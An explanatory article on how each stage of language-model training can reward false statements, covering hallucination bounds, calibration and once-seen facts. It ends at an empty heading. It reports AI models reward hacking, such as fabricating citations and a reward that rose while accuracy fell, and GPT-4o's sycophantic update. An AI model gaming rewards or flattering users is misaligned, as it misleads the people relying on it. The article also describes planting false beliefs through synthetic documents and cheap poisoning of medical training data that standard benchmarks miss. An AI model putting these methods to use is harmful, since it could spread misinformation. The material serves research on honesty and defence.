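# Preventing training pipelines from rewarding falsehood in language models

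## How training can reward a false statement

A large language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities learned from examples. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train them in stages, and each stage adjusts the model to do better on some measure, such as how well it predicts the next word of a document, how closely it matches an example answer, or how highly a judge scores its reply. None of these measures is the same as truth, though true statements often score well on them. When a false statement scores better, training can leave the model more inclined to make it than to give the facts or admit ignorance.

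*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training at the Allen Institute for AI, one of the few developers to publish its whole procedure. The institute first trained its larger reasoning model on about 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, academic papers and code. Later stages used about 2.25 million example answers, 200,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and 105,000 prompts with automatic scoring. Pretraining and its follow-up phases took roughly 47 of the 56 days in total.

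### Falsehoods, lies and honesty

A statement is false if it does not match the facts, whatever produced it. A hallucination is a plausible false statement presented as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a widely used chatbot that was asked for the birthday of the researcher Adam Kalai and produced three different dates, all wrong.

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines a lie as a false statement that some process has selected because it benefits the speaker, with little or no pressure on it to be true. Between people, a lie usually requires an intention to deceive. The paper drops that requirement for AI because it is unclear what a language model believes and because the harm does not depend on intent. Its example is a system trained to write whatever gets clicks. Such a system could learn to lie by generating plausible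 statements and generalising about which ones score well, even if its owner never thought about falsehood. On this definition, training with a reward could turn random errors into lies without anyone intending it.

True statements can also mislead, as when an assistant reports the one trial a drug passed and omits the four it failed. Evans and colleagues call a system "broadly truthful" if it avoids misleading people as well as stating falsehoods, and is clear and open about the limits of its knowledge. Their standard requires only that a system avoid falsehoods, because they consider broad truthfulness too vague to enforce. The narrower standard still gives users some protection against misleading answers, because they can ask a truthful system whether its last answer was misleading.

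That leaves the difference between truthful and honest. Evans and colleagues write each as a condition on every statement S:

- Truthful: if the model states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the model states S, then the model believes S.

Suppose a railway station opened in 1874 and a model internally represents the year as 1871. If it says 1871, it is honest and not truthful. If it says 1874 because the user hinted at that year, it is truthful on this point and not honest. (A model that makes no statements at all satisfies both conditions, so either one needs a companion demand for useful answers.)

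Evans and colleagues argue that requiring honesty alone is not enough, though it may seem fairer than requiring truth because no system can be right about everything. Checking for honesty means establishing what a model believes, and a developer who wanted to avoid the check could build a system whose beliefs nobody can read. It can also be unclear who is responsible for a falsehood when several parties are involved. A company spokesperson may sincerely repeat what colleagues know to be false, and a network of AI systems could do the same. Their last argument is the most relevant to training. Suppose a training process rewards a certain false claim and also penalises the model for contradicting its own beliefs. The model can then get the reward and avoid the penalty by coming to believe the claim. Evans and colleagues call this "strategic delusion", and a model trained this way would pass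 an honesty check.

A truthfulness standard also has a weakness, because somebody has to decide what is true. Evans and colleagues concede that every mechanism for deciding this will make errors, and that political interests could capture it. They settle on a rule against "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. They still see a place for honesty checks alongside this rule. Checking truthfulness and checking honesty require different evidence, since an archive can show when the station opened but not what the model represents.

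### A question with a 30% chance

Now let a user ask when the station opened, and let the model have a 30% chance of naming the right year. It can name a year, or it can abstain, which means declining to give an answer, for instance with "I don't know". A grader that awards 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else pays a guess

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 points on average,

and pays "I don't know" 0. The guess would still win at 3%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that under this kind of grading abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. A deduction for errors can reverse the order: with one point off for a wrong year, the same guess averages −0.4.

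Right-or-wrong grading comes late in the pipeline, though, and the station question meets several other measures first.

### Pretraining

Pretraining produces the base model, which has learned only to predict text. At each position in a document, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that follows. If a local history reads "the station opened in 1874" and the model gave 1874 a probability of 0.3, the loss is −ln 0.3, about 1.2, and training lowers it by raising the probability of 1874. If the document had misprinted the year as 1871, training would have raised the probability of 1871 in the same way. As OpenAI notes, pretraining attaches no "true" or "false" labels to statements. It therefore favors true statements only to the extent that the documents are true.

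Training on human text also doesn't reliably teach a model when to abstain. Evans and colleagues point out that the people who wrote the text said "I don't know" about gaps in their own knowledge, which differ from the model's. For example, someone writing the history of a station has usually looked up the year, so the text gives a year even where the model should abstain.

Pretraining favours calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues borrow the example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. They show that a weak form of calibration follows from the loss itself. If a model's probabilities were systematically too high or too low for a class of outputs, rescaling them would reduce the loss, so training tends to correct them.

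A calibrated model can still make many false statements. The model in our example names a wrong year in up to 70% of samples, even though it is perfectly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that answers every question wrongly, reports 0% confidence each time, and has no calibration error.

### Fine-tuning on example answers

A base model continues text and may not answer a question. Developers therefore fine-tune it on example answers, usually with the same next-token loss as in pretraining but on far fewer texts. This stage favours answers that resemble the examples. In the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) sums it up as teaching "form".

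Whether the training examples are true depends on whoever wrote or filtered them. For Olmo 3's reasoning model, other language models wrote most of the answers. Ettinger and colleagues ran test cases on the code and used small programs to check that responses obeyed precise instructions. The filters they list for general chat remove things like incomplete reasoning, repetition and unwanted topics, but none compares a factual claim with a source.

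An example that gives 1874 for our station would teach the model that year. For the thousands of stations missing from the examples, the model mostly learns to answer a question about a date with a confident date. If some of the examples show abstention, the model can apply that pattern to other stations too.

### Learning what judges prefer

Many questions have no single correct reply to imitate, so developers collect comparisons. A judge picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The judge was originally a person and is now often another language model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek built the reward model for helpfulness in its R1 system. DeepSeek had one of its earlier models judge each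 pair four times, with the order of the answers randomised. It kept only pairs with a clear difference in score and balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, which left 66,000 pairs. These precautions remove noise and a known bias towards long answers, but they do not add any knowledge that the judge lacked.

Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3's reasoning model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. They took the preferred answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion, without judging the individual answers. The preferred answer is more likely to be true only because the larger model is right more often.

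The judge may have to choose between "It opened in 1871, when the line reached the coast" and "I don't know". Unless the judge knows the station or looks it up, the only visible difference is that the false answer is more detailed and confident. A reward model trained on many such choices can learn to reward detail and confidence.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. DeepSeek-R1 and Olmo 3 both use versions of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to one prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each. Answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the signal as "entirely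 about the relative value" of an answer among its peers, so how good the answer is in absolute terms does not affect it.

DeepSeek sampled sixteen answers per question. Suppose that on the question about the station, five answers give the right year, ten give a wrong one and one is "I don't know". If the grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the average reward is 5/16, or about 0.31.

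| Answer | Reward | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|
| Right year (5 samples) | 1 | +0.69 |
| Wrong year (10 samples) | 0 | −0.31 |
| "I don't know" (1 sample) | 0 | −0.31 |

DeepSeek also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the size of each answer's adjustment but not its direction. Olmo 3 omits that step. This stage rewards truth more directly than any earlier one, since it reinforces the correct year. But it discourages the abstention exactly as much as a false year. The fifteen guesses average slightly above zero, so training favors naming some year over declining to name one. If all sixteen answers had been wrong, every reward would equal the average and the group would provide no training signal. Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups. This stage therefore does least to correct a model on the questions furthest beyond its knowledge.

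The published results do not show how much this happens in practice. Guo and colleagues report that R1 correctly answered 17.8% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA before the first round of reinforcement learning and 28.2% after it. The share fell to 24.9% after another round of fine-tuning, then rose to 30.1% after the final round of reinforcement learning. Their stage-by-stage comparison does not separate wrong answers from abstentions, so the gains could come from better recall, more guessing, or both.

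Much of the reward in these pipelines comes from mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. For open-ended chat, Olmo 3's reward was a score between 0 and 1 from another language model, which had no reference answer. This makes reward hacking possible, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Verma reports a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Guo and colleagues did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks, and they used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because longer exposure could lead to hacking. Our 30% guess is a borderline case of reward hacking, because when the guess is right, the grader has made no mistake and the problem is what the scoring rule rewards.

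Invented references are a clearer candidate, since a fake citation looks as good as a real one to anyone who does not check. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to twelve openly available models, from base models to models at later stages of training. The fabrication rate was 4.8% before the later stages and 56.7% after. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the later-stage models but not in the base models. Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, and it favoured the later-stage models' output 86% of the time, largely because they cited more.

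These results are consistent with reward hacking but do not establish it. Naboulsi predicted that the rise would be steepest where fabrication is most tempting, but it was not. Instruction-following could also explain the results, since a model that has learned to follow instructions will supply references when asked. Only an experiment that changes the reward during training could distinguish between the two explanations.

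### Choosing between candidate models

Training produces many candidate models, and developers keep some and drop the rest. This selection determines which habits survive, though it does not change any single model. Ettinger and colleagues trained versions of Olmo 3 at several learning rates, picked the best by their scores on a suite of benchmarks, and then tried a set of informal "vibe-test" questions. Kalai and colleagues observe that developers also use scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms.

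If two candidates each get a thousand questions like the one about the station, one that always guesses will score about 300 points and make 700 false statements, while one that always abstains will score no points and make no false statements. A ranking by accuracy keeps the guesser. Real models show a milder version of this problem. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, so o4-mini ranks slightly higher on accuracy.

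Some rankings, such as the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, are based on users' votes between pairs of answers rather than on correctness. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents that a few providers could privately test many variants there and publish only the best. In its simulation, trying 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points without changing the model family's average quality. This process selects whatever pleases voters, including confident errors they fail to notice.

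Reward and selection both failed in an April 2025 release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, try to please users, even by validating their doubts and fuelling their anger. According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting agreeableness. Some experts had raised concerns about the model's style of communication, but the usual evaluations and small user trials revealed no problems, and no test specifically measured excessive agreeableness. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results and began withdrawing it three days later.

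## Why true training text still produces false answers

A base model repeats falsehoods from its training documents, so cleaning the documents would help, but only in part. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model should make false statements about certain kinds of facts even if its training text contains no errors. They compare generating true statements with recognising them, and show that a calibrated model that is bad at recognising true statements must also generate false ones.

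### The classification bound

A finite set of plausible texts splits into valid texts, V, and errors, E. For hallucination, E contains every text with at least one falsehood, and V contains the rest, including "I don't know". The training text comes only from V. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that a text it generates belongs to E.

Kalai and colleagues then set up a classification problem that they call "Is it valid?" (IIV). Half of the test items come from the same source as the training text, and the right verdict on them is "valid". The other half are errors picked from E at random, each with the same chance. The language model does not have to give its verdict in words, because it already assigns a probability to every text. If that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, the text counts as valid, and otherwise as an error. The share of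 wrong verdicts is err_iiv. The theorem is

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, so it is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration on the texts to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. It is the gap between how often the model generates such texts and how often they occur in the source of the training text.

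The proof treats the two kinds of wrong verdict separately:

- **A false text counts as valid.** The model generates this text with a probability above 1/|E|, but the text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. Such texts therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.
- **A valid text counts as an error.** Suppose such texts make up a share b of the training source, and so b/2 of the test. By the definition of δ, the model generates below-threshold texts with a probability of at least b − δ. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, since there are |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The remainder must be false.

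Adding the two parts gives the bound. The proof does not rely on neural networks or next-word prediction. A version for prompted models has the same form, with valid and false responses counted for each question.

### Birthdays, capitals and spelling

Suppose the training text never gives a certain person's birthday. Ignoring leap years and abstention, one date is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so all 365 dates are classified as errors. This misclassifies only the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The lower bound on the model's error rate is then 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and its actual error rate is 364/365.

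To estimate how many birthdays the text leaves out, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. It uses the share of observations that occur exactly once to approximate the chance that the next observation will be new. This works because a document removed at random can be treated as the next to arrive, and its fact is new to the remaining documents only if it appeared once in the full set.

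If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text give a birthday that appears nowhere else in the text, about 20% of further birthday statements would be about people whose birthday the text never gave. About 20% of a calibrated base model's own birthday statements would also be about such people, and almost all of those dates would be wrong. So the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong, if each person comes up as often in the questions as in the text.

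This does not mean that the model gets the once-seen birthdays themselves wrong. Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm that memorises every birthday it has seen, even once, and guesses evenly among the dates for everyone else. It is perfectly calibrated, and its error rate is still close to the once-seen share. The lower bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

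where sr is the once-seen share (the "singleton rate") and N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples and a share of 20%, the second and third terms each take off about half a percentage point, which leaves 19% before δ. With only a million examples, the third term alone takes off about 12 points.

Kalai and colleagues prove this by treating the missing birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training, which is valid because those birthdays had no influence on training. Any classifier's expected error on test items about people with missing birthdays is then one half, and the theorem's factor of 2 cancels that half, leaving the whole missing share.

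Kalai and Vempala (2023) published an earlier version of the result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their analysis did not include prompts or abstention. They called facts that appear only once in the training data "monofacts" and explained why a corpus covering much of the web would still contain many of them. Developers remove duplicate documents, minutes of public meetings contain details that nobody repeats, and in many natural distributions a constant share of items appears only once however large the sample grows.

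Country capitals are different because nearly all of them appear many times in the training text. Their once-seen share is close to zero, so the bound is uninformative. Models rarely get capitals wrong. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn and apply to new sentences, so err_iiv is low.

The general theorem also covers errors not caused by missing facts. A trigram model, an older kind of language model, predicts each word from only the previous two, so its choice between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of" cannot depend on whether the sentence began with "she" or "he". If the two openings are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

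### Calibration and the way out

The theorem is informative only when δ is small. Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models, which keeps δ small because δ is the size of the slope of the loss as one scales the probabilities of all above-threshold texts up or down together, and that slope is zero at a minimum of the loss.

Experiments on related kinds of calibration mostly agree. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. In more than 650 tests on four families of models, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including small ones. Models with later training were often overconfident. In one family, a version fine-tuned on example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but a version further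 trained on preference pairs did not. However, *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) finds overconfidence on multiple-choice questions after fine-tuning on instructions alone, so it is not settled which stage causes the overconfidence.

A system can avoid hallucination entirely without contradicting the theorem. OpenAI's preprint gives the example of a system that answers from a database and a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no errors, and the bound allows this because the system's δ is large, since it abstains far more often than the training text does. Later training can also make a language model abstain more, though the model becomes less calibrated in the sense that δ measures. Vempala, one of the theorem's four authors, said in a December 2025 talk that such training could in principle reduce hallucination to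 zero.

Losing calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination, though. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use Kalai and Vempala's setting and find that a model that gives any probability to statements outside its training data hallucinates with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. A larger corpus alone does not change this. To avoid hallucinating, the model has to abstain or keep to statements it has seen.

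A model that abstains when unsure can withhold many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. Lowering its error rate to 5% by withholding the least confident answers also discards 52% of the correct ones. Even a well-calibrated model can have similar confidence in its right and wrong answers.

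### How much rests on the assumptions

Some of the theorem's assumptions make its result conservative. It assumes the training text has no errors, but real text has many, which should only raise the model's error rate. The version with prompts also assumes that users' questions resemble those in the training data, and Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the questions differ.

The once-seen result also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way, which is reasonable for a date in a fixed format but not for most statements. Kalai and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when a fact can be worded in several ways, though their proof does not cover that case. Nakkiran and colleagues found that calibration held across short answers and full sentences, which suggests that the argument does not depend on a fixed format.

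The most important assumption is that facts are random, so nothing in the text helps a model guess a fact it leaves out. Few facts are fully random. Knowing when a railway line was built makes it easier to guess when one of its stations opened, which is how a model could have a 30% chance of giving the right year without having seen it.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption. It supposes that some unseen statements are plausible candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true. A model that asserts such candidates should then produce between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β) true statements for every false one. If each candidate has a 30% chance of being true, that is three true statements for every seven false ones. Patterns in the data therefore weaken the bound, but the model still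 produces false statements along with its correct guesses.

### Experiments with once-seen facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link directly by controlling how often each fact appeared. They first trained bigram models, which predict each word from the one before, on 10,000 film records listing actors, director, genre and year. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This slope is compatible with the theory because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

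They then fine-tuned four small, older language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on invented biographies. The models again hallucinated less when the monofact rate was lower. Next, they deliberately made the models miscalibrated by repeating some of the examples. For the smallest T5 model, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times in the last third of training, and hallucination fell by about 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, while a model trained without the repetition kept improving.

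The GPT-2 result is much weaker, though more relevant to current chatbots, which mostly share GPT-2's decoder-only design. Late repetition increased hallucination in both GPT-2 models. Early repetition reduced it, but only by 8–10%. The measure can also overstate the method's benefit, because it counts falsehoods in text that the model generates without a question. A model can score better by producing the repeated biographies more often, without learning anything about the other people. Miao and Kearns warn of this bias.

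Uzunoglu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a newer model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They fine-tuned it to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. On materials held out from the same database, a higher share led to more false proposals and more correct ones. When they trained for three or five passes over the data instead of one, calibration worsened and correct proposals on newer materials no longer rose with the share. Removing rare facts from the training text could therefore also reduce a model's ability to find new ones.

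Both experiments fine-tuned models on narrow data, which differs greatly from pretraining on the web. Evidence from a full corpus is only correlational. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) searched 1.3 trillion tokens of training text for the word sequences in test questions and found that questions with more common wording produced fewer hallucinations on average. However, common wording only roughly indicates that a fact is stated often. Frequency also doesn't explain some errors. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) points out that a model may answer each part of a question correctly and still pick the wrong name when it combines the parts.

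### Facts the model has seen and still gets wrong

The once-seen account most clearly fails to explain why models have often invented references to books and articles. Publications tend to be mentioned on web pages, in CVs and in other papers, so few of them should appear only once in the training text. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

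Guo and Li (2026) make this idea precise in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. They assume that the training data contains every fact and that the model may reject anything else, so missing data cannot cause errors. The model only has to distinguish a list of random facts from a vast number of plausible non-facts, using limited memory. Guo and Li prove that if the model must accept every fact and may wrongly accept a share ε of the non-facts, it needs log₂(1/ε) bits per fact. That is about 6.6 bits when ε is 1%. Each halving of ε adds one bit, so the memory needed per fact grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

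Guo and Li show that, under the usual logarithmic loss, a model with too little memory to store every fact does best by giving high confidence to all the facts and the same high confidence to some non-facts, rather than by forgetting facts or becoming unsure of them. They found this pattern in small models they trained on random strings and in larger ones they fine-tuned on book numbers (ISBNs). Raising the confidence needed for an answer removes some false answers but also rejects more facts. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) also treats limited memory as a cause of error separate from missing data, and proves a bound that combines the two.

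Giving a model more memory for facts, or a database to consult, helps with facts that somebody has recorded. But if no available source gives a person's birthday, the model can only guess or abstain.

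## False and unfamiliar claims in training data

Kalai and colleagues derive their bound for training text without errors, but real documents contradict each other. One web page may give 1874 for the station in our example, and another may give 1871. Curators, the people who choose and prepare training data, can remove an error, label it, outweigh it or rewrite it. They also choose the example answers for fine-tuning, where even a true answer can do harm if the model has not already learned the fact.

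### Documents that contradict each other

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so that neither kind was more frequent. In one version of the data, the errors were random. In another, all errors on a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

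Researchers usually test such a model by comparing the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer. This flatters the truth. Suppose half of all mentions of our station give 1874 and the other half are spread evenly over ten wrong years. A model that simply copies these frequencies gives 1874 a probability of 50% and each wrong year 5%. The right year wins every comparison, yet the model names a wrong year half the time. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced:

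share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each wrong answer)).

With one correct and one wrong solution per problem, a model that copies frequencies scores 50%, however many forms the errors could take.

When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%. The score rose to 77.6% when the correct answer was compared with only the one error in the data, and the model ranked the correct answer higher in 87.4% of pairs. The model did prefer correct answers, but the pairwise measures made this preference look three or four times as large. Smaller models showed no preference on these problems, though on a second set of problems, models with 12 million parameters or more did. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the four sizes of model scored between 43.5% and 48.8%, and the shortfall from 50% was roughly half as large when the right and wrong answers had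 the same length.

The difference seems to depend on whether the model can predict the error. Krestnikov tested this by keeping the set of possible wrong answers fixed and changing how the training data picked one. When the pick was random, models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters gave the correct answer a share of about 55–57%. When the pick depended on one digit of the problem, a pattern the models could learn, the share fell to 43–45%. The explanation is unsettled, because the fall could also mean the models had become less sure of the correct answer without coming to favour the false one. The models also favoured the truth over one false rule of a different design, and Krestnikov cannot explain why.

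The first version of the paper proposed that models prefer truth because one true system takes less space to describe than many unrelated errors. Krestnikov has withdrawn the experiments that seemed to support this theory. In one of them, going from one false rule to two raised the rate of pairwise wins from 47% to 79%, while the share stayed at about 48%.

Frequency can easily outweigh any preference for truth. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%. The pairwise measure is fair because a single rule gives only one wrong answer per problem. Random errors did less damage. With four random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct answer a probability of 36%, compared with the 20% it would have given by copying frequencies.

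So scattered misprints of a date partly cancel out, but a mistake that hundreds of sites have copied from each other does not. Krestnikov found the same with ordinary prose. The models showed no preference for original Wikipedia paragraphs over versions in which names had been swapped consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan". All these models are far smaller than commercial ones, about which Krestnikov makes no claims.

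### Documents that carry a warning

A curator may want to keep a false document and mark it as false. *Negation Neglect* (2026) tested this by training models on documents that make an invented claim and repeatedly label it false. The models' average belief in the claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6%. Without the labels it rose to 92.4%, so labeling prevented only about 4% of the increase. Negating the claim within the sentence that states it largely prevented the models from coming to believe it.

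Next-token training may explain this. Suppose a page warns that what follows is false and then continues "The station opened in 1871". Training raises the probability of 1871 after "The station opened in", just as it would without the warning. The model could learn to expect 1871 only after a warning, but the loss doesn't require it to distinguish the two cases. In "The station did not open in 1871", the words before the year are different, so the model isn't trained to assert the false date.

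Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had already found something similar in *Believe It or Not*. They fine-tuned models on thousands of invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. In one experiment they put a disclaimer at the top of every document, and in another they also listed which parts were false. The disclaimers reduced belief in claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on more plausible claims. When they asked the model directly whether such documents were trustworthy, it easily recognised that they were false. Either it did not use this ability during training, or it learned the claims anyway.

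Slocum and colleagues found one kind of framing that did work. They trained a model on chats that opened with instructions saying a set of claims was false and telling the model to pretend they were true. When the instructions were removed after training, the model did not believe the claims. The researchers suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. Putting the same instructions at the top of documents instead of chats only partly protected the model from believing the claims.

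Curators therefore cannot rely on a "debunked" banner above a rumour. Even a fact-checking article could spread a claim if it quotes the claim in full and rebuts it three paragraphs later. The experiments exaggerate the risk in one respect, because they used many documents about the same claim, while a web-scale corpus would often include other pages with the correct version.

### How firmly models hold false claims

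Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model trained on a false claim would do more than repeat it when asked. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F used the wrong temperature when it wrote software for an oven and when it estimated a bakery's maintenance budget. Researchers told models trained this way that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should reason from first principles, but this lowered belief in the false claims only slightly. Most of the false beliefs also persisted through a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. In tests on a model built for longer reasoning, reasoning for longer did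 not consistently reduce belief either.

The least plausible claims were less stable. The model trained on the inverse cube law applied it in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it.

Slocum and colleagues also used probes, small classifiers that predict a property such as truth from a model's internal activations. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most implanted claims as true. Probes whose training data included other implanted falsehoods classified most of the claims as false, but missed every invented event dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated before then.

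False claims may also affect how a model represents unrelated facts. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports an experiment on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Before training, a probe on the larger model gave true statements an average score 0.88 higher than false ones. After training on one of three false claims, the gap was between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on ordinary conversations left the gap unchanged, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75. A change of subject matter could therefore explain much of the effect, and the test used only 40 statements.

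Models believe a claim less firmly when it appears only in a prompt. Slocum and colleagues found that models often dropped such claims when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model to accept whatever facts a tagged block of its prompt contains. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but several turns of pushback still undid the belief more easily than when the model had learned the claim from documents.

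### How little false text is enough

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public training dataset. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation, and the resulting models were more likely to make medical errors. These models scored as well as unaltered ones on the standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the increase in errors.

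In Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the researchers report that one million tokens of vaccine misinformation among 100 billion raised harmful content by 4.8%. The misinformation came from 2,000 articles, which they generated for five dollars. According to TechSpot, the damage extended to medical subjects that the false articles did not cover. The researchers estimated that the same attack on a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100.

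Slocum and colleagues found that belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. Alber and colleagues used a similar amount, but the comparison is loose because Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model on concentrated false text, while Alber and colleagues scattered theirs through a far larger corpus.

An attacker also has to get the text into the corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that attackers can do this through public comment sections, where anyone can add text to somebody else's web page. They also developed a method for estimating how much of this text survives web crawling and developers' filters. Attackers could easily make their articles consistent with one another, and Krestnikov's models failed to discount consistent errors.

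### True answers that the model does not know

A model may become less accurate even if a curator checks every example answer against a reliable source, because the examples teach it to state facts that it did not learn in pretraining. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) were the first to test this idea carefully, using a Google model from 2023, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

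The researchers put each question to the base model with ten different sets of worked examples, each time collecting its most probable answer and sixteen random samples. If the correct answer never appeared, they classified the fact as unknown. They divided known facts into three groups, depending on whether the most probable answer was always, sometimes or never right. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each category and tested it on other questions. They report results for training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, and for training that ran for 50 passes over the data.

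| Facts in the fine-tuning examples | Accuracy, stopped early | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, so stopping early avoided most of the harm. Long training on unknown facts also damaged knowledge that had been secure. On questions that the base model had always answered correctly, accuracy fell to 55.8%. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the effect in mixed datasets with a fitted line:

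accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where K is the share of the dataset made up of known facts that the model has learned to reproduce, and U is the same for unknown facts. With a dataset that is half known and half unknown, learning only the known half gives about 40.6%. Learning everything gives 36.4%, slightly worse than learning nothing.

The best training examples were facts that the model only sometimes got right. Examples it always got right gave it less practice in recalling uncertain facts, and it did worse on those in the test.

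Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the harm from unfamiliar facts in fine-tuning data depends on how they are mixed with familiar ones, as well as on how many there are. They invented people with four attributes, including a birth year and a university, and taught a model about some of them in a further round of pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model on data in which every example of one attribute was about people it had never seen. The model's accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for the people it did know. Its accuracy also fell on the other attributes and on questions about real people and places. The harm was much smaller when some examples of the same attribute were about people the model knew, and a small set of only unfamiliar examples could do more harm than a larger mixed set.

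Internal weights, called attention, control how much each earlier word contributes to the next word a model produces. After training on text about unfamiliar people, the model gave less attention to the person's name and relied more on the wording of the question. Dang and colleagues largely reversed the effect by adding a small amount of known material late in training.

### Answers that the model judges to be true

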